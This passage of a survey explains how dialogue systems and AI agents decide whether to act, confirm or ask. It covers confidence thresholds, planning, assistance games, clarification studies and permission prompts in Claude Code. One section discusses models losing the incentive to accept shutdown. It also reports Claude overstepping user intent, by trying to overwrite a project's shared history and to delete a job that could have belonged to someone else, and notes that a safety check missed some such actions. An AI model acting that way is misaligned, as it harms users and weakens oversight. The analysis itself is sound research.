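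In one of his examples, the user says "I can see a mailbox". If Higgins recognizes this correctly but rejects it, it has to get the same information another way. A mailbox rules out 78.2% of the possible locations, while an average phrase rules out 33.6%, so replacing it takes log(1 − 0.782)/log(1 − 0.336), or 3.7, average phrases. At 15 syllables each, that is 56 syllables. If Higgins accepts the phrase when the user said something else, it has a 78.2% chance of excluding the true location. Finding the user's location takes 97 syllables, so the mistake adds an expected 76 syllables.

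Skantze then added the cost of each kind of confirmation and the chance that it fails. The thresholds below follow from his figures.

| What the user seems to say | Ask again | Confirm explicitly | Confirm implicitly | Accept silently |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "I can see a *mailbox*" | Below 0.11 | 0.11 to 0.76 | 0.76 to 0.83 | Above 0.83 |
| "I can see a *two* storey building" | Below 0.71 | Never | Never | Above 0.71 |
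| "I want to go to an *ATM*" | Below 0.47 | 0.47 to 0.96 | Never | Above 0.96 |

The number of storeys rules out so few locations that a question about it uses more syllables than it saves. A wrong destination adds an average of 262 syllables, because the user may walk all the way there before finding out, so Higgins should nearly always confirm the destination. With a single set of thresholds for all three phrases, Higgins would ask unnecessary questions about one and miss mistakes in another.

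Skantze didn't compare these thresholds with hand-set ones in live dialogues. He also notes that changing the thresholds would change the dialogues, and therefore the syllable counts used to estimate the thresholds, so a designer would have to repeat the estimate several times. Counting syllables leaves out harm that occurs after the conversation, such as a payment to the wrong person.

Errors can also be measured by their effect on task success. *A principled approach for rejection threshold optimization in spoken dialog systems* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) does this for a system that reserves conference rooms. It uses logistic regression to estimate how much each type of error changes the log-odds of completing the task, then uses the results to set a separate threshold for rejecting answers in each dialogue state. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each wrong answer the system accepts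 lowers the log-odds by 1.5, and each right answer it rejects lowers them by 0.3. If *p* is the probability that an answer is right, the system should accept it when (1 − *p*) × 1.5 is less than *p* × 0.3, which means when *p* is above 0.83. In a state where rejecting a right answer lowers the log-odds by 0.9, the threshold falls to 0.63.

Bohus and Rudnicky had found in earlier work on Communicator, the flight-booking system, that accepting wrong answers did more harm than rejecting right ones. Their fitted estimates of the harm from errors in the room system agreed with their intuitions and with experience of using it. This agreement is encouraging, but a trial of the new thresholds would be stronger evidence.

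Good thresholds also depend on accurate beliefs. For *Error Awareness and Recovery in Conversational Spoken Language Interfaces* (2007), Bohus gave 40 non-native English speakers one of two versions of the room system, which differed only in how they updated their beliefs. One used simple hand-written rules, and the other used a model trained on past dialogues. The trained model raised task success from 73.7% to 81.3%, a difference that became statistically significant once Bohus allowed for each session's word error rate. At a word error rate of 30%, the estimated success rate was 78% with the trained model and 64% with the rules. Users with the trained model also finished successful tasks in fewer turns. A developer whose system makes bad decisions should therefore check the probabilities as well as the thresholds.

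### Doing nothing as a third choice

Unlike a system answering a telephone caller who has already asked for something, an assistant that offers help unprompted also has to consider that the user may want nothing from it. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) addressed this problem with LookOut, a program that read each email the user opened in Microsoft Outlook and estimated the probability that the user would want to look at the calendar or schedule an appointment. It could then open the calendar and fill in the details, ask whether the user wanted this, or do nothing.

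Horvitz assigns a utility between 0 and 1 to each combination of what the program does and what the user wants. These numbers are invented:

| | User wants to schedule | User doesn't |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Open the calendar | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Ask | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| Do nothing | 0.40 | 0.90 |

If the program couldn't ask, it should act when the probability is above

*p*\* = harm of unwanted action / (harm of unwanted action + benefit of wanted action)

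Here the threshold is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6), or 0.6. Adding the option to ask replaces this threshold with two. It is then best to do nothing below 0.31, ask between 0.31 and 0.82, and act above 0.82.

The thresholds depend on the utilities, which change with the situation. Suppose the user is concentrating on something else, so that asking a question has a utility of only 0.70 if they want to schedule and 0.50 if they don't. The program should then ask only when the probability that they want to schedule is between 0.57 and 0.63. LookOut let users set the utilities or the thresholds themselves. It also waited longer before offering help with longer messages, because Horvitz had found that people take more time to read them before they are ready for help.

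LookOut could also do part of the task. If it couldn't identify the day of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the right week and let the user choose, so even a poor guess caused the user little trouble. An assistant asked to "optimize the code" could similarly measure where the program spends its time before it changes anything.

Horvitz does not report testing whether the thresholds helped, and LookOut's training data could lead it to act wrongly even if the rule was sound. He trained its classifier on about 1,000 emails, half of them relevant to the calendar. If only one email in ten is relevant in a real inbox, a score of 0.82 from such a classifier corresponds to a probability of about 0.34. Without a correction, LookOut would open the calendar in cases where it should have asked. It kept learning from its user's behaviour, which could reduce the error over time.

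### Planning more than one question ahead

The calculations so far compare acting now with asking one question and then acting. This comparison can undervalue a question whose main benefit is to prepare for another one.

Suppose a caller is equally likely to want a ticket to Austin or Boston. The system loses 1 point for each question it asks, gains 10 for buying the right ticket and loses 10 for buying the wrong one. The speech recogniser returns the right city 80% of the time, with independent errors. After one answer, the leading city has a probability of 0.8, so buying that ticket would add 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 10 = 6 points on average.

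The answer to a second question has a 68% chance of agreeing with the first, which would raise the probability to 0.94 and the value of buying to 8.82. If the answers disagree, the two cities are equally likely again and buying is worth nothing on average. The expected value after a second question is therefore 0.68 × 8.82, or 6, the same as buying now, and asking carries a penalty of 1. A system that looks one question ahead would buy the ticket now.

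But if the answers disagree, the system can ask a third time instead of buying. The best strategy is to keep asking until one city is two answers ahead. This raises the expected value after the first answer from 6 to 6.88. The system asks an average of 2.9 questions per call and buys the right ticket 94% of the time, while the short-sighted system asks one question and is right 80% of the time. After subtracting the penalty for asking questions, the planning system averages 5.88 per call and the short-sighted system averages 5.00.

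In this example the planned strategy is still a threshold on the belief, at 0.94 instead of 0.8. Planning can do more than a threshold when the best question depends on the alternatives, because a threshold uses only the top probability. If Boston has a probability of 0.6 and Austin has the other 0.4, the system could ask "Austin or Boston?" If the other 0.4 is spread over 50 cities, it should probably ask for the city again.

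Williams and Young made the general case for planning in 2007, arguing that confidence thresholds, tracking several hypotheses and automatic planning were separate attempts to cope with recognition errors, and that a POMDP combines them. Their planner outperformed hand-written strategies, but those strategies neither kept a belief nor planned, so the result doesn't show how much planning itself contributed. The Forbidden City guide allows a better comparison because all its planning methods used the same model. The method that never asked about the user's intention completed far fewer requests.

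Fixed thresholds stayed in use because they are easy to inspect and need little data. A planner needs a model of how users will respond to every question, and its strategy is only as good as that model. If the recogniser makes the same mistake each time, as it did with the 61A, a system that asks until two answers agree will buy the wrong ticket with high confidence. Skantze recognises that POMDPs can plan and weigh rival hypotheses, but presents his own method as easier to apply and scale. AT&T combined the two approaches in Pittsburgh, using hand-written rules to act on a statistical belief about what the user wanted.

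### Uncertainty as a reason to defer

In *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Hadfield-Menell and colleagues turned a similar idea into a general model of how a machine should serve a person. In this model, called an assistance game, a person and a machine act in the same world and receive the same reward, but only the person knows what the reward depends on. The machine starts with a prior over the possibilities and learns from what the person says and does.

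A slot-filling dialogue is close to a special case of an assistance game, with the caller's trip as the hidden part of the reward. The main difference is that a dialogue POMDP models the user's behaviour as fixed probabilities, whereas in an assistance game the person also chooses actions that help the machine learn.

In a companion paper, *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues examined when such a machine would let a person stop it. For example, an assistant might be considering whether to delete some old files. It estimates an 80% chance that the user wants this, which would make deletion worth 10, and a 20% chance that the user needs the files, which would make it worth −20. Deleting them now is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 on average, and doing nothing is worth 0. If the assistant asks first and the user always decides correctly, it deletes the files only when the user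 wants it to, which is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 on average. Even if the interruption lowers this by 1, asking is worth 7, which is still more than deleting the files now.

In symbols, with *U* as the unknown value of the action, E[max(*U*, 0)] is never less than max(E[*U*], 0). The difference is the most value the machine should give up to let the person decide. If the machine is certain about *U*, the difference is zero. The machine has reason to ask because it is uncertain and the person knows their own interests better. If the user decides wrongly with probability *e*, proposing the deletion is worth 8 − 12*e* before accounting for the interruption. If the interruption reduces that value by 1, the assistant should stop asking once *e* exceeds 25%.

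The main objection is that all of this depends on the machine's model of the person. Suppose the developer's list of possibilities contains only "wants the files deleted", worth 10, and "doesn't mind", worth 2. Deleting them has a positive value either way, so the assistant has no reason to ask. If the user objects, the assistant can only interpret the objection as a mistake. This is the problem of the missing goal again, because the user's real wish has a probability of zero in the model. Ryan Carey's *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018) shows that errors in the machine's prior or in its set of possible rewards can remove its incentive to accept shutdown.

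Milli and colleagues, including some of the originators of assistance games, partly replied in *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017). They agreed that performance suffers when the machine's model leaves out something the person cares about, and studied ways for the machine to detect this from the person's orders. If many orders make no sense under the model, the model is probably wrong, and the machine should obey more often. This works best when early orders concern small matters, so that the machine can discover the problem before it does something harmful, such as deleting the files.

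A developer can also reserve some probability for "none of these" and assign a large loss to acting in that case. The assistant would then have a reason to ask even when it is sure that one listed possibility is better than the others. But someone has to choose the probability and the loss, and both could be wrong. The simplest protection is a rule outside the calculation, such as always asking before deleting files. The rule works even if the model is wrong, though the user has to answer an unnecessary question each time the model is right. That seems worthwhile for actions that are rare and hard to reverse.

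### Choosing a question by what it would reveal

Language-model assistants can ask about anything, so they need a way to choose between questions as well as a threshold for asking. One measure is expected information gain, the average amount by which the answer would reduce uncertainty about the goal:

*I* = *H*(*G* | *x*) − E[*H*(*G* | *x*, *Q*, *A*)]

*H* is entropy, *G* the user's goal, *x* the conversation so far, *Q* the question and *A* the answer. The earlier sample of 20 readings of "optimize the code" gives speed a probability of 0.60, memory 0.25, readability 0.10 and running cost 0.05. Asking "Do you want it to run faster?" would provide 0.97 bits of information about the goal on average. A question that offers all four readings would provide 1.49 bits, because the answer would identify the goal.

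But a question can provide a lot of information and still not be worth asking. Suppose an agent has to tidy a folder and is unsure whether to name the files by date or by title, with equal probabilities. Asking would provide one bit, but if a wrong choice costs 4 to put right and the other costs are as before, the question is worth 0.5 × 2 − 1, or zero. The agent also estimates a 5% chance that the "old drafts" it is about to delete include a signed contract. Asking about this would provide only 0.29 bits, but if losing the contract would cost 200, the question is worth 0.05 × 218 − 1, or 9.9. An assistant that always picked the most informative question would ask about the file names first.

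Deng and colleagues trained a small model to ask questions that made the true goal more probable. During training, a strict simulated user revealed details only in answer to specific, relevant questions, so vague requests for more information earned nothing. When they tested the questioner with five different agent models, average task success rose from 23.6% without questions to 27.3% with them. The questioner asked 1.2 questions per task but added only 0.3 steps overall, because the answers saved the agents some other steps. A larger model without this training asked 2.6 questions per task, and average success fell slightly, to 23.0%.

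The reward mattered too. When Deng and colleagues used another language model's ratings of the questions' quality as the reward, success on airline tasks fell to 8.0%, below the 14.3% that the agent achieved without asking questions. Apparently, a question can be rated highly without helping with the task.

As Deng and colleagues raised the limit on questions, the agent's average success in one test rose from about 15% to over 21%, then levelled off or fell. They think the extra exchanges distracted the agent. When they gave it the user's full goal at the start, it completed only 18% of the tasks, compared with 15.4% when the goal was vague, so most of its failures had causes that asking the user could not have fixed.

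### Asking the user or looking it up

Much of the information an agent lacks is available from a database rather than from the user. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) examined 19,022 steps from simulated customer-service tasks and found that 89.1% of the missing information concerned the outside world, such as whether a booking could be changed, while 10.9% concerned the user's wishes. The proportion would differ in work such as writing or design, where fewer of the relevant facts are in a database.

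If a customer asks for a later flight, for example, the agent should ask what "later" means and look up the ticket number itself. To separate the two kinds of uncertainty, the method of Li, Zhang and colleagues samples five interpretations of the user's goal and estimates the probability of each possible next action under each interpretation:

uncertainty about the user = *H*(average over interpretations) − average *H*

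uncertainty about the world = average *H*

Suppose a request has two equally likely interpretations. If the agent would certainly search for evening flights under one and for tomorrow's flights under the other, the first quantity is one bit and the second is zero, so the agent should ask the user. If the agent is evenly divided between changing the booking and refusing under both interpretations, the first quantity is zero and the second is one bit, so it should check the airline's rules. The arithmetic is the same as for the group of trackers in the previous section, but here disagreement between interpretations is a sign of an unclear request rather than a lack of knowledge.

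If the agent's uncertainty about what the user wants is above a threshold, it asks the user. If only its uncertainty about the facts is above the threshold, it looks for evidence. Otherwise, it acts. It checks what the user wants first because that often determines which facts it needs.

| Method | Average success | Questions to the user | Separate checks of the facts | Total steps |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
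| Agent alone | 17.40% | None | None | 28.90 |
| Best earlier method | 23.60% | 2.40 | None | 23.50 |
| Asking the user only | 25.15% | 2.03 | None | 23.20 |
| Checking the facts only | 22.85% | None | 8.48 | 30.70 |
| Choosing between them | 28.17% | 2.20 | 4.79 | 21.33 |

The test had only 115 shop tasks and 50 airline tasks, so the gain of three to five points over the alternatives could be partly due to chance. The advantage over an unaided agent is more certain. It also appeared with stronger agents, one of which rose from 37.12% to 48.20%, and in a newer set of tasks that included telephone support. Absolute scores aren't comparable across papers. With the same agent model, Deng and colleagues' questioner scored 17.8% in their own test and 22.85% when Li, Zhang and colleagues ran it.

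The step counts don't include the computation needed to sample interpretations. The two ratings that Matsnev asked agents to give require less computation, but they can reduce success. On copies of real websites, the success rate fell from 32.1% with a single confidence rating to 19.2% with both ratings. When only the agent with two ratings failed, it had often used much of its reasoning to judge whether the request was clear and little to decide what to do next. A separate component can decide whether to act, confirm or ask without adding to the agent's work, but it makes the system slower.

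None of these three methods sets its threshold by how much harm a wrong action would do. Matsnev applied one value to every action, and Li, Zhang and colleagues chose the thresholds that best matched labels on 240 steps. An agent therefore needs to be no more certain to cancel a flight than to look one up. A developer could fix this by applying the cost formula to each tool, with a low *C* for searches and a high one for payments. This would do little to raise benchmark scores, because the benchmarks count completed tasks and score a harmless failure the same as one that cancels a user's holiday.

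### Acting when every reading leads to the same action

An assistant doesn't always need to clarify an unclear request. If a group choosing a flat hasn't said whether price or distance matters more, but the same flat is best either way, the assistant doesn't need to ask. In the threshold formula, *p* should be the probability that the action is right, which can be close to 1 even when no single interpretation of the request is likely.

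Li, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Ask, Relax, or Act?*, tested whether language models recognise such cases. They wrote 4,320 problems about allocating objects, scheduling meetings, choosing flats and matching pairs, and used exact solvers to find the right response. If some action was acceptable under every possible preference or objective, the model should take it. If each possibility had a solution but no action suited them all, the model should ask the question that would decide between them. If nothing met the requirements, it should propose the smallest permitted change to them, since learning more about preferences would not make a solution possible. The problems came in pairs with the same kind of uncertainty, but only one of each pair called for a question or a change.

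GPT-6 Astra chose the right kind of response 92.57% of the time. Of its 321 errors, 303 were on problems where it should simply have acted. It held back unnecessarily on 14% of those problems, but chose wrongly on fewer than 1% of the problems that needed a question or a change. Claude Sonnet 5 also made most of its errors, 468 of 551, on problems where it should have acted. This seems at odds with the finding that models seldom ask for clarification, but these prompts listed asking as a possible response, which probably led the models to treat any missing preference as a reason to ask.

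Li, Lin and colleagues improved the models' accuracy by changing the instructions. The new instructions specified exactly what each kind of response should contain and had the models give evidence for their choice, such as the action they would take under each possibility. On a subset of the problems, this raised GPT-6 Astra's accuracy from 92.59% to 97.59% and Claude Sonnet 5's from 85.74% to 94.21%. The change makes each response somewhat longer but doesn't add questions for the user.

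An assistant could do the same with "optimize the code". It would write down what it would do to improve speed, memory use, readability and running cost, and ask only if the actions differ in a way that matters. Removing a needlessly repeated calculation, for example, might improve both speed and running cost. But real requests are harder than these problems, in which the possible preferences and objectives were given. The assistant has to list the possible readings itself and may leave out the right one.

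## Wording a confirmation and interpreting the answer

A system that checks its interpretation with the user has to word the question and then interpret the reply, and either step can fail. Bohus gives an example from RoomLine, the room-booking system he used to test belief updating. RoomLine asked "Did you say 10 a.m.?" and the caller answered "yes until noon", which the recogniser turned into "guest until one". The caller had confirmed the start time and added an end time, but the system received neither the "yes" nor the right end time.

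### What callers do when a confirmation is wrong

An explicit confirmation always takes an extra turn, while an implicit one takes none if the value is right, because the caller just answers the next question. *Spoken Dialog Challenge 2010* (Black, Burger and colleagues) compares three systems that took calls from Pittsburgh bus passengers. The system that confirmed extensively averaged 16.2 turns per call, one that often confirmed implicitly averaged 11.0, and the one that confirmed least averaged 9.6. The system with implicit confirmations still had the longest calls, at 126 seconds, because it always asked for one piece of information at a time. The systems differed in many other ways, so these figures give only a rough idea of how much confirmations lengthen a call.

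Implicit confirmations cause more trouble when the value is wrong. In one Dutch call, a caller asked for trains from Eindhoven to Reuver, and the system asked on what day they wanted to travel to Winsum. The caller repeated both stations and added a time, eight o'clock. The system then asked on what day they wanted to go to Utrecht at eight in the morning. The caller corrected the time and the station, and the system asked where they wanted to leave from to reach Utrecht. Questions like these take the destination for granted, so the caller has to reject part of the question instead of answering it.

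This call is one of 120 dialogues between 20 people and two train-timetable systems that Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues used in *Error Detection in Spoken Human-Machine Interaction* (2001). They analysed 443 confirmations and the replies to them. They counted a confirmation as wrong if it contained a recognition error or a mistaken assumption, for example that the caller wanted to travel that day.

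| | Explicit, right | Explicit, wrong | Implicit, right | Implicit, wrong |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of confirmations | 211 | 116 | 87 | 29 |
| Average words in the reply | 1.7 | 3.4 | 3.2 | 7.1 |
| Reply contains "yes" or similar | 92.8% | 6.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Reply contains "no" or similar | 0% | 56.6% | 0% | 15.4% |
| Reply corrects a value | 0% | 72.6% | 0% | 92.3% |
| Reply repeats a value | 8.5% | 23.9% | 2.4% | 61% |

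A system that relies on hearing a "no" to detect errors would miss 43% of its wrong explicit confirmations and about 85% of its wrong implicit ones. After an explicit confirmation, the absence of a "yes" is a better sign of an error. Callers left out the "yes" in 94% of their replies to wrong explicit confirmations, and 88% of the replies without a "yes" followed an error. A caller can also say "yes" while correcting part of what the system said, as in "Yes, but to Amsterdam Amstel".

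The 92.3% figure for corrections after a wrong implicit confirmation is probably too optimistic. It rests on only 29 cases, and Krahmer and colleagues left out 44 replies, including those in which callers accepted a wrong value. Bohus kept such replies when he analysed 449 RoomLine sessions. Users immediately corrected 250 of 279 wrong explicit confirmations (90%), but only 111 of 229 wrong implicit ones (48%). They corrected another 49 of the implicit ones later, bringing the total to 70%. When RoomLine mentioned a wrong value only in passing, as in "I found 3 rooms Monday between 2 and 4 p.m.", users immediately corrected it only 30% of the time.

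Of the 69 wrong implicit confirmations that users never corrected, only 14 affected whether they could complete the task. If RoomLine wrongly inferred that someone needed a whiteboard, for example, the person could still book a suitable room. Users may therefore leave a wrong value uncorrected because it is harmless. If a system saved the whiteboard as a preference for future bookings, it would be treating an error as something the user had confirmed.

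In *Problem Spotting in Human-Machine Interaction* (1999), Krahmer, Swerts and colleagues suggested confirming implicitly while a call goes well and switching to explicit confirmations at signs of trouble. The signs they looked for in a caller's reply were more than eight words, an unusual word order and a corrected value. At least one sign appeared after 95% of wrong explicit confirmations and 92% of wrong implicit ones, and more than 90% of the replies with a sign followed an error. They did not test the switch in live calls.

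People had labelled these signs by hand. A working system would have a harder task, because a recogniser that gets "Reuver" wrong once may also get the correction wrong. In the 2001 paper, a program that used only the hand-labelled confirmations and corrections classified 96.1% of replies correctly, compared with 68.2% for always guessing that there was no error. Krahmer and colleagues also describe later experiments that used the recogniser's own output and the system's recent questions, and reached 90%.

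### How far a reply should move the belief

Suppose a system gives route 61C a probability of 0.6, asks whether that is right, and hears "yes". If there is a 5% chance that the reply is wrong or that the system has misread it, the new belief is

0.6 × 0.95 / (0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.05) = 0.57 / 0.59 = 0.966

This leaves a 3.4% risk that the route is wrong. In the earlier penalty example, that is just low enough to act if the penalty for a mistake is 10, but too high if it is 200. If the system had heard "no", its belief that the route is right would have fallen to 0.073.

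The same calculation works for any reply if the system knows how likely that reply is when the value is right and when it is wrong. Bohus's counts of what the recogniser returned give both probabilities for RoomLine. The table shows the results for a starting belief of 0.6.

| Recognised reply | Explicit: right / wrong | New belief | Implicit: right / wrong | New belief |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
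| "Yes" or similar | 87% / 1% | 0.99 | 28% / 7% | 0.86 |
| "No" or similar | 1% / 61% | 0.02 | 5% / 27% | 0.22 |
| Anything else | 12% / 38% | 0.32 | 67% / 66% | 0.60 |

The 1% figures come from only a few replies, so the beliefs of 0.99 and 0.02 are less certain than they look. The last row is more reliable, and it shows that the belief should hardly change when a user replies to an implicit confirmation with neither a "yes" nor a "no".

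Unless RoomLine detected a "no" or a new value in the user's reply, its hand-written rules assumed that the old value was right and raised the confidence in it to 0.95. Looking for new values helps, since some users correct an error without saying "no". But users let about half of the wrong values pass, so even a system that detected every correction should raise a belief of 0.6 only to about 0.74 when there isn't one.

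*Constructing Accurate Beliefs in Spoken Dialog Systems* (Bohus and Rudnicky, 2005) proposed learning these updates from past dialogues. Bohus later trained separate logistic regression models for each kind of confirmation on RoomLine sessions containing 8,278 user turns. Their inputs included the type of reply, whether it contained a new value, and how often the recogniser had been right when it returned the value in question. The table shows how often the system's judgement of a value was wrong.

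| Confirmation | Before the reply | Hand-written rules | Learned model | Simple rule with a perfect transcript |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Explicit | 30.8% | 16.5% | 4.4% | 4.1% |
| Implicit | 30.3% | 26.1% | 14.0% | 18.3% |
| Value mentioned in passing | 15.2% | 14.9% | 9.4% | 12.4% |

The learned model made 73% fewer errors than the hand-written rules after explicit confirmations and 46% fewer after implicit ones. After implicit confirmations, it also did better than a simple rule that had a perfect transcript of the reply. That rule treated a value as right unless the user corrected it, while the model could also use information about which values the recogniser often got wrong. The model also learned that when the recogniser returned only "small" after an explicit confirmation, the user had probably said "no".

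The model weighted the same answer differently depending on the question. With the other inputs unchanged, a "yes" instead of a "no" multiplied the odds that the value was correct by about 2,700 after an explicit confirmation, but only by about 27 after an implicit one.

Bohus and Rudnicky later found a flaw in their 2005 evaluation. They had chosen the model's inputs using all the data, including the parts held back for testing. Further experiments on several problems suggested that this made little difference. The 40-person trial described in the previous section is also independent evidence for the learned model, which helped new users complete their tasks.

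### Confirming in the user's terms

Even a correctly recognised "no" can mislead the system if the question is badly worded. Williams listened to the Pittsburgh calls in which people had rejected the correct day. One caller said "today" on a Friday, and the system asked "Did you say Friday?" Another said "tonight" and the system asked "Did you say today?" In both cases the system asked about the right day but used a different word from the caller's, so "no" was a truthful answer.

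A better user model would have reduced the harm done by the confusing wording. Suppose the system gives a probability of 0.8 that the caller means today, and the wording leads 20% of callers to say "no" even when the day is right. If 90% say "no" when it is wrong, a "no" should lower the probability to 0.47. AT&T's user model assumed that callers would never say "no" to the right day, so the system treated the "no" as near-proof of an error. Rewording the question would have been simpler than modelling the confusion it caused.

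The system could have asked "You want buses for today, Friday?" This repeats the caller's word and shows how the system interpreted it. Repeating the word alone would check only whether the system recognized it correctly. If someone calls at half past midnight and asks for a bus "tonight", they may mean the next hour or the coming evening, and they would say "yes" to "tonight" either way.

Typed requests make this difference more important. An assistant has no trouble reading "optimize the code", so it gains little by asking "Do you want me to optimize the code?" A user who wants a faster program would say "yes", and so would one who wants it to use less memory. The reply is equally likely under both readings, so it doesn't change the assistant's belief about which one the user meant. The assistant would learn more by saying "I'll make it faster, but it will use about twice as much memory.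 Is that all right?", because a user who is short of memory would then have a reason to object.

### When the system has understood nothing

Sometimes the recogniser returns nothing usable, and the system has no value to confirm. Bohus gave RoomLine ten ways to respond. Suppose it has just asked whether the user wants a small room or a large one. Some of its options were:

| Strategy | What RoomLine does | When it is likely to help |
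| --- | --- | --- |
| Ask for a repeat | "Can you please repeat that?" | A door slammed while the user was speaking |
| Ask for other words | "Can you please try to rephrase that?" | The user's wording was outside the system's grammar |
| Offer choices | Lists replies it can understand, including "I don't care" | The user doesn't know what the system accepts |
| Move on | Suggests a particular room | The task can continue without an answer |
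| Stay silent | Waits for the user to speak again | The user can tell that something went wrong |

Bohus reviewed earlier comparisons and found wide agreement that a system shouldn't keep repeating exactly the same question. Repetition frustrates users, and frustration is associated with poorer recognition. One study linked apologies to less frustration, but a set of industry guidelines advised against them.

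Asking the user to repeat an answer also has a drawback, because a recogniser that has just made an error may well make another. Krahmer and colleagues cite a study by Levow in which the recogniser made an error 16% of the time after a correct recognition, but 44% of the time after an incorrect one. They think this is because people pronounce words unnaturally clearly when they notice the system has misheard them. Some words and voices are also harder to recognise, which would produce the same pattern.

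Bohus describes an experiment by Skantze in which human operators stood in for the system and saw the recogniser's output for a conversation about a map. When the output made no sense, the operators seldom said so and instead asked another question about the task. RoomLine could similarly replace "How can I help you?" with "For which day do you need the room?" The narrower question makes the next answer easier to predict.

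The best recovery strategy depends on what went wrong, which the system often can't determine. Bohus therefore had Carnegie Mellon's bus-information system use data from its own calls to estimate how likely each strategy was to work in the current situation. The system recovered from these failures significantly more often than with its hand-written policy.

Asking users to repeat a typed request is almost useless, but offering choices and asking a narrower question should still help. For example, "Which matters more, speed or memory?" makes it clearer what the user needs to specify than "Could you clarify?" does.

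### When a "yes" carries little information

Software agents ask for a different kind of confirmation when they need permission to act. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, used to ask by default before running commands or changing files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests and describes "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives a later figure of 97%.

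A high approval rate doesn't prove that people approve without reading, because if 97% of commands are safe and useful, a careful reader will also approve 97%. To find out what people miss, Anthropic had a research company recruit 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. About 17% rejected it when it appeared early in a session, and about 5% did after 50 or more prompts. An automated check blocked 89% of the same commands.

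The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than ordinary users and may have been less careful. Anthropic also had an interest in the result, because it was replacing most permission prompts with the automated check. But the decline during sessions is what fatigue would produce, and many users seem to find the prompts a nuisance, since a quarter of interactive sessions start with them switched off.

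If real users behave like the testers, their approval is very weak evidence that a command is safe. For example, if one command in 100 is dangerous, and users approve every safe command and 86.4% of the dangerous ones, an approved command still has a 0.87% chance of being dangerous, compared with 1% before review. After 50 prompts, approval would lower the risk only to 0.95%. By contrast, RoomLine was about 87 times as likely to get a "yes" to an explicit confirmation when the value was right as when it was wrong. Its callers knew what time they wanted, whereas a programmer has to work out what a command will do.

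Users seem to examine plans more closely than individual permission requests. They reject 39% of the plans Claude Code presents before starting work, compared with 3% of permission requests. A plan is easier to compare with what the user wants, and it requires one decision instead of dozens. However, some users may reject a good plan just to adjust it, and in its experiment, Anthropic did not plant dangerous steps in plans. The rejection rate therefore suggests that people read plans, but it doesn't measure how many bad ones they would catch.

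Permission prompts might also work better if they stated the consequence. A command such as "git reset --hard" can discard work that the user hasn't yet saved to the project's history. Rather than show the command, the prompt could say "This will permanently discard your changes to 14 files." Anthropic's test didn't compare wordings, so it doesn't show how much this would help. A similar experiment could show half of the testers the command and the other half its consequence. With about 1,050 testers in total, it would have roughly an 80% chance of detecting an increase in the catch rate from 13.6% to 20%.

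Even careful approval covers only what the user had in mind when they gave it. Anthropic tested an earlier version of its automated check on 52 real actions Claude took that went beyond what users wanted, and the check let 17% through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had agreed to it. One user had said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes), and the agent tried to overwrite the project's shared history. In other cases, the check treated approval of one action as permission for a similar one.

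Another user asked Claude to "cancel my job". Claude searched a shared computing cluster, chose the job with the most similar name and tried to delete it, although that job could have belonged to someone else. The user would have answered "yes" to "Should I cancel your job?" whichever job Claude had picked. Claude would have had to give the job's name, owner and start time to find out whether it had the right one.

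## Training the decision rule with rewards and simulated users

A designer can set thresholds by hand, as AT&T did in Pittsburgh, or use reinforcement learning, in which an algorithm finds a policy by trial and error. The designer defines a reward, which scores each conversation, and the algorithm adjusts the policy to raise the average score. This usually takes more conversations than a research group can collect from people, so most groups train against a user simulator, a program that imitates a user. The quality of the reward and the simulator limits how good the policy can be.

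### What the usual reward encourages

Most of the systems in this field used some version of

*R* = 20*S* − *T*

where *S* is 1 if the conversation succeeds and 0 if it fails, and *T* is the number of turns. Young and colleagues connect this choice to PARADISE, a method that uses regression to predict users' satisfaction from measurements of their dialogues. Success and length are usually the most important predictors.

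*On-line policy optimisation of spoken dialogue systems via live interaction*, by Gašić, Jurčíček and colleagues, includes two dialogues from a telephone guide to Cambridge. The task was to find a pub that allows children and has a television, and to get its address, phone number and postcode. In the better dialogue, the system offered one pub, switched to the Avery when the caller mentioned children and television, and then gave all three details. This dialogue took four turns, so the reward was 16.

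In the other dialogue, from about a week earlier in training, the system also offered the Avery. When the caller asked whether it allowed children, the system gave its phone number. Several turns later, the system said that the caller was looking for a French restaurant. The dialogue ended after eight turns without success, for a reward of −8. The caller had heard the name and number of a suitable pub, but the reward would have been the same if the system had offered one that had closed down.

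The formula also determines when the system should ask another question. Each question loses 1 point and success gains 20, so a question is worth asking only if it raises the chance of success by more than five percentage points. That threshold may suit a pub guide, but not a system that can delete things. For a toy voicemail system that saves or deletes messages, Gašić and colleagues used a reward of 10 for the right action, −100 for the wrong one and −1 for each question.

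The table compares the best policies under the two rewards, assuming that saving and deleting are equally likely, the recogniser gets 30% of answers wrong, errors are independent, and calls can be any length.

| Right action / wrong action / question | Best time to act | Average questions | Wrong actions |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 / 0 / −1 | When one option is two answers ahead | 3.4 | 15.5% |
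| 10 / −100 / −1 | When one option is four answers ahead | 9.3 | 3.3% |

Even the second reward scores deleting a wanted message the same as keeping an unwanted one. A designer who considers mistaken deletion worse has to give it a separate penalty.

Paek (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning for Spoken Dialogue Systems*, points out that designers almost always set rewards by intuition, although small changes to the rewards can greatly alter a system's behaviour. A fixed reward can also be wrong for some users. Someone comparing holiday prices may want a long conversation, but a penalty for every turn teaches the system to end it early.

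### Making the policy small enough to learn

No algorithm can try every action for every possible belief, so most systems reduce the belief to a short summary before choosing an action. The Cambridge pub guide used the Hidden Information State model, which tracks groups of whole goals, but its policy received only four features: the probabilities of the two most likely dialogue states, the share of the database that matched the most likely one, and the type of the user's last act. The policy chose among 11 general actions, such as "confirm", and hand-written rules filled in what to confirm.

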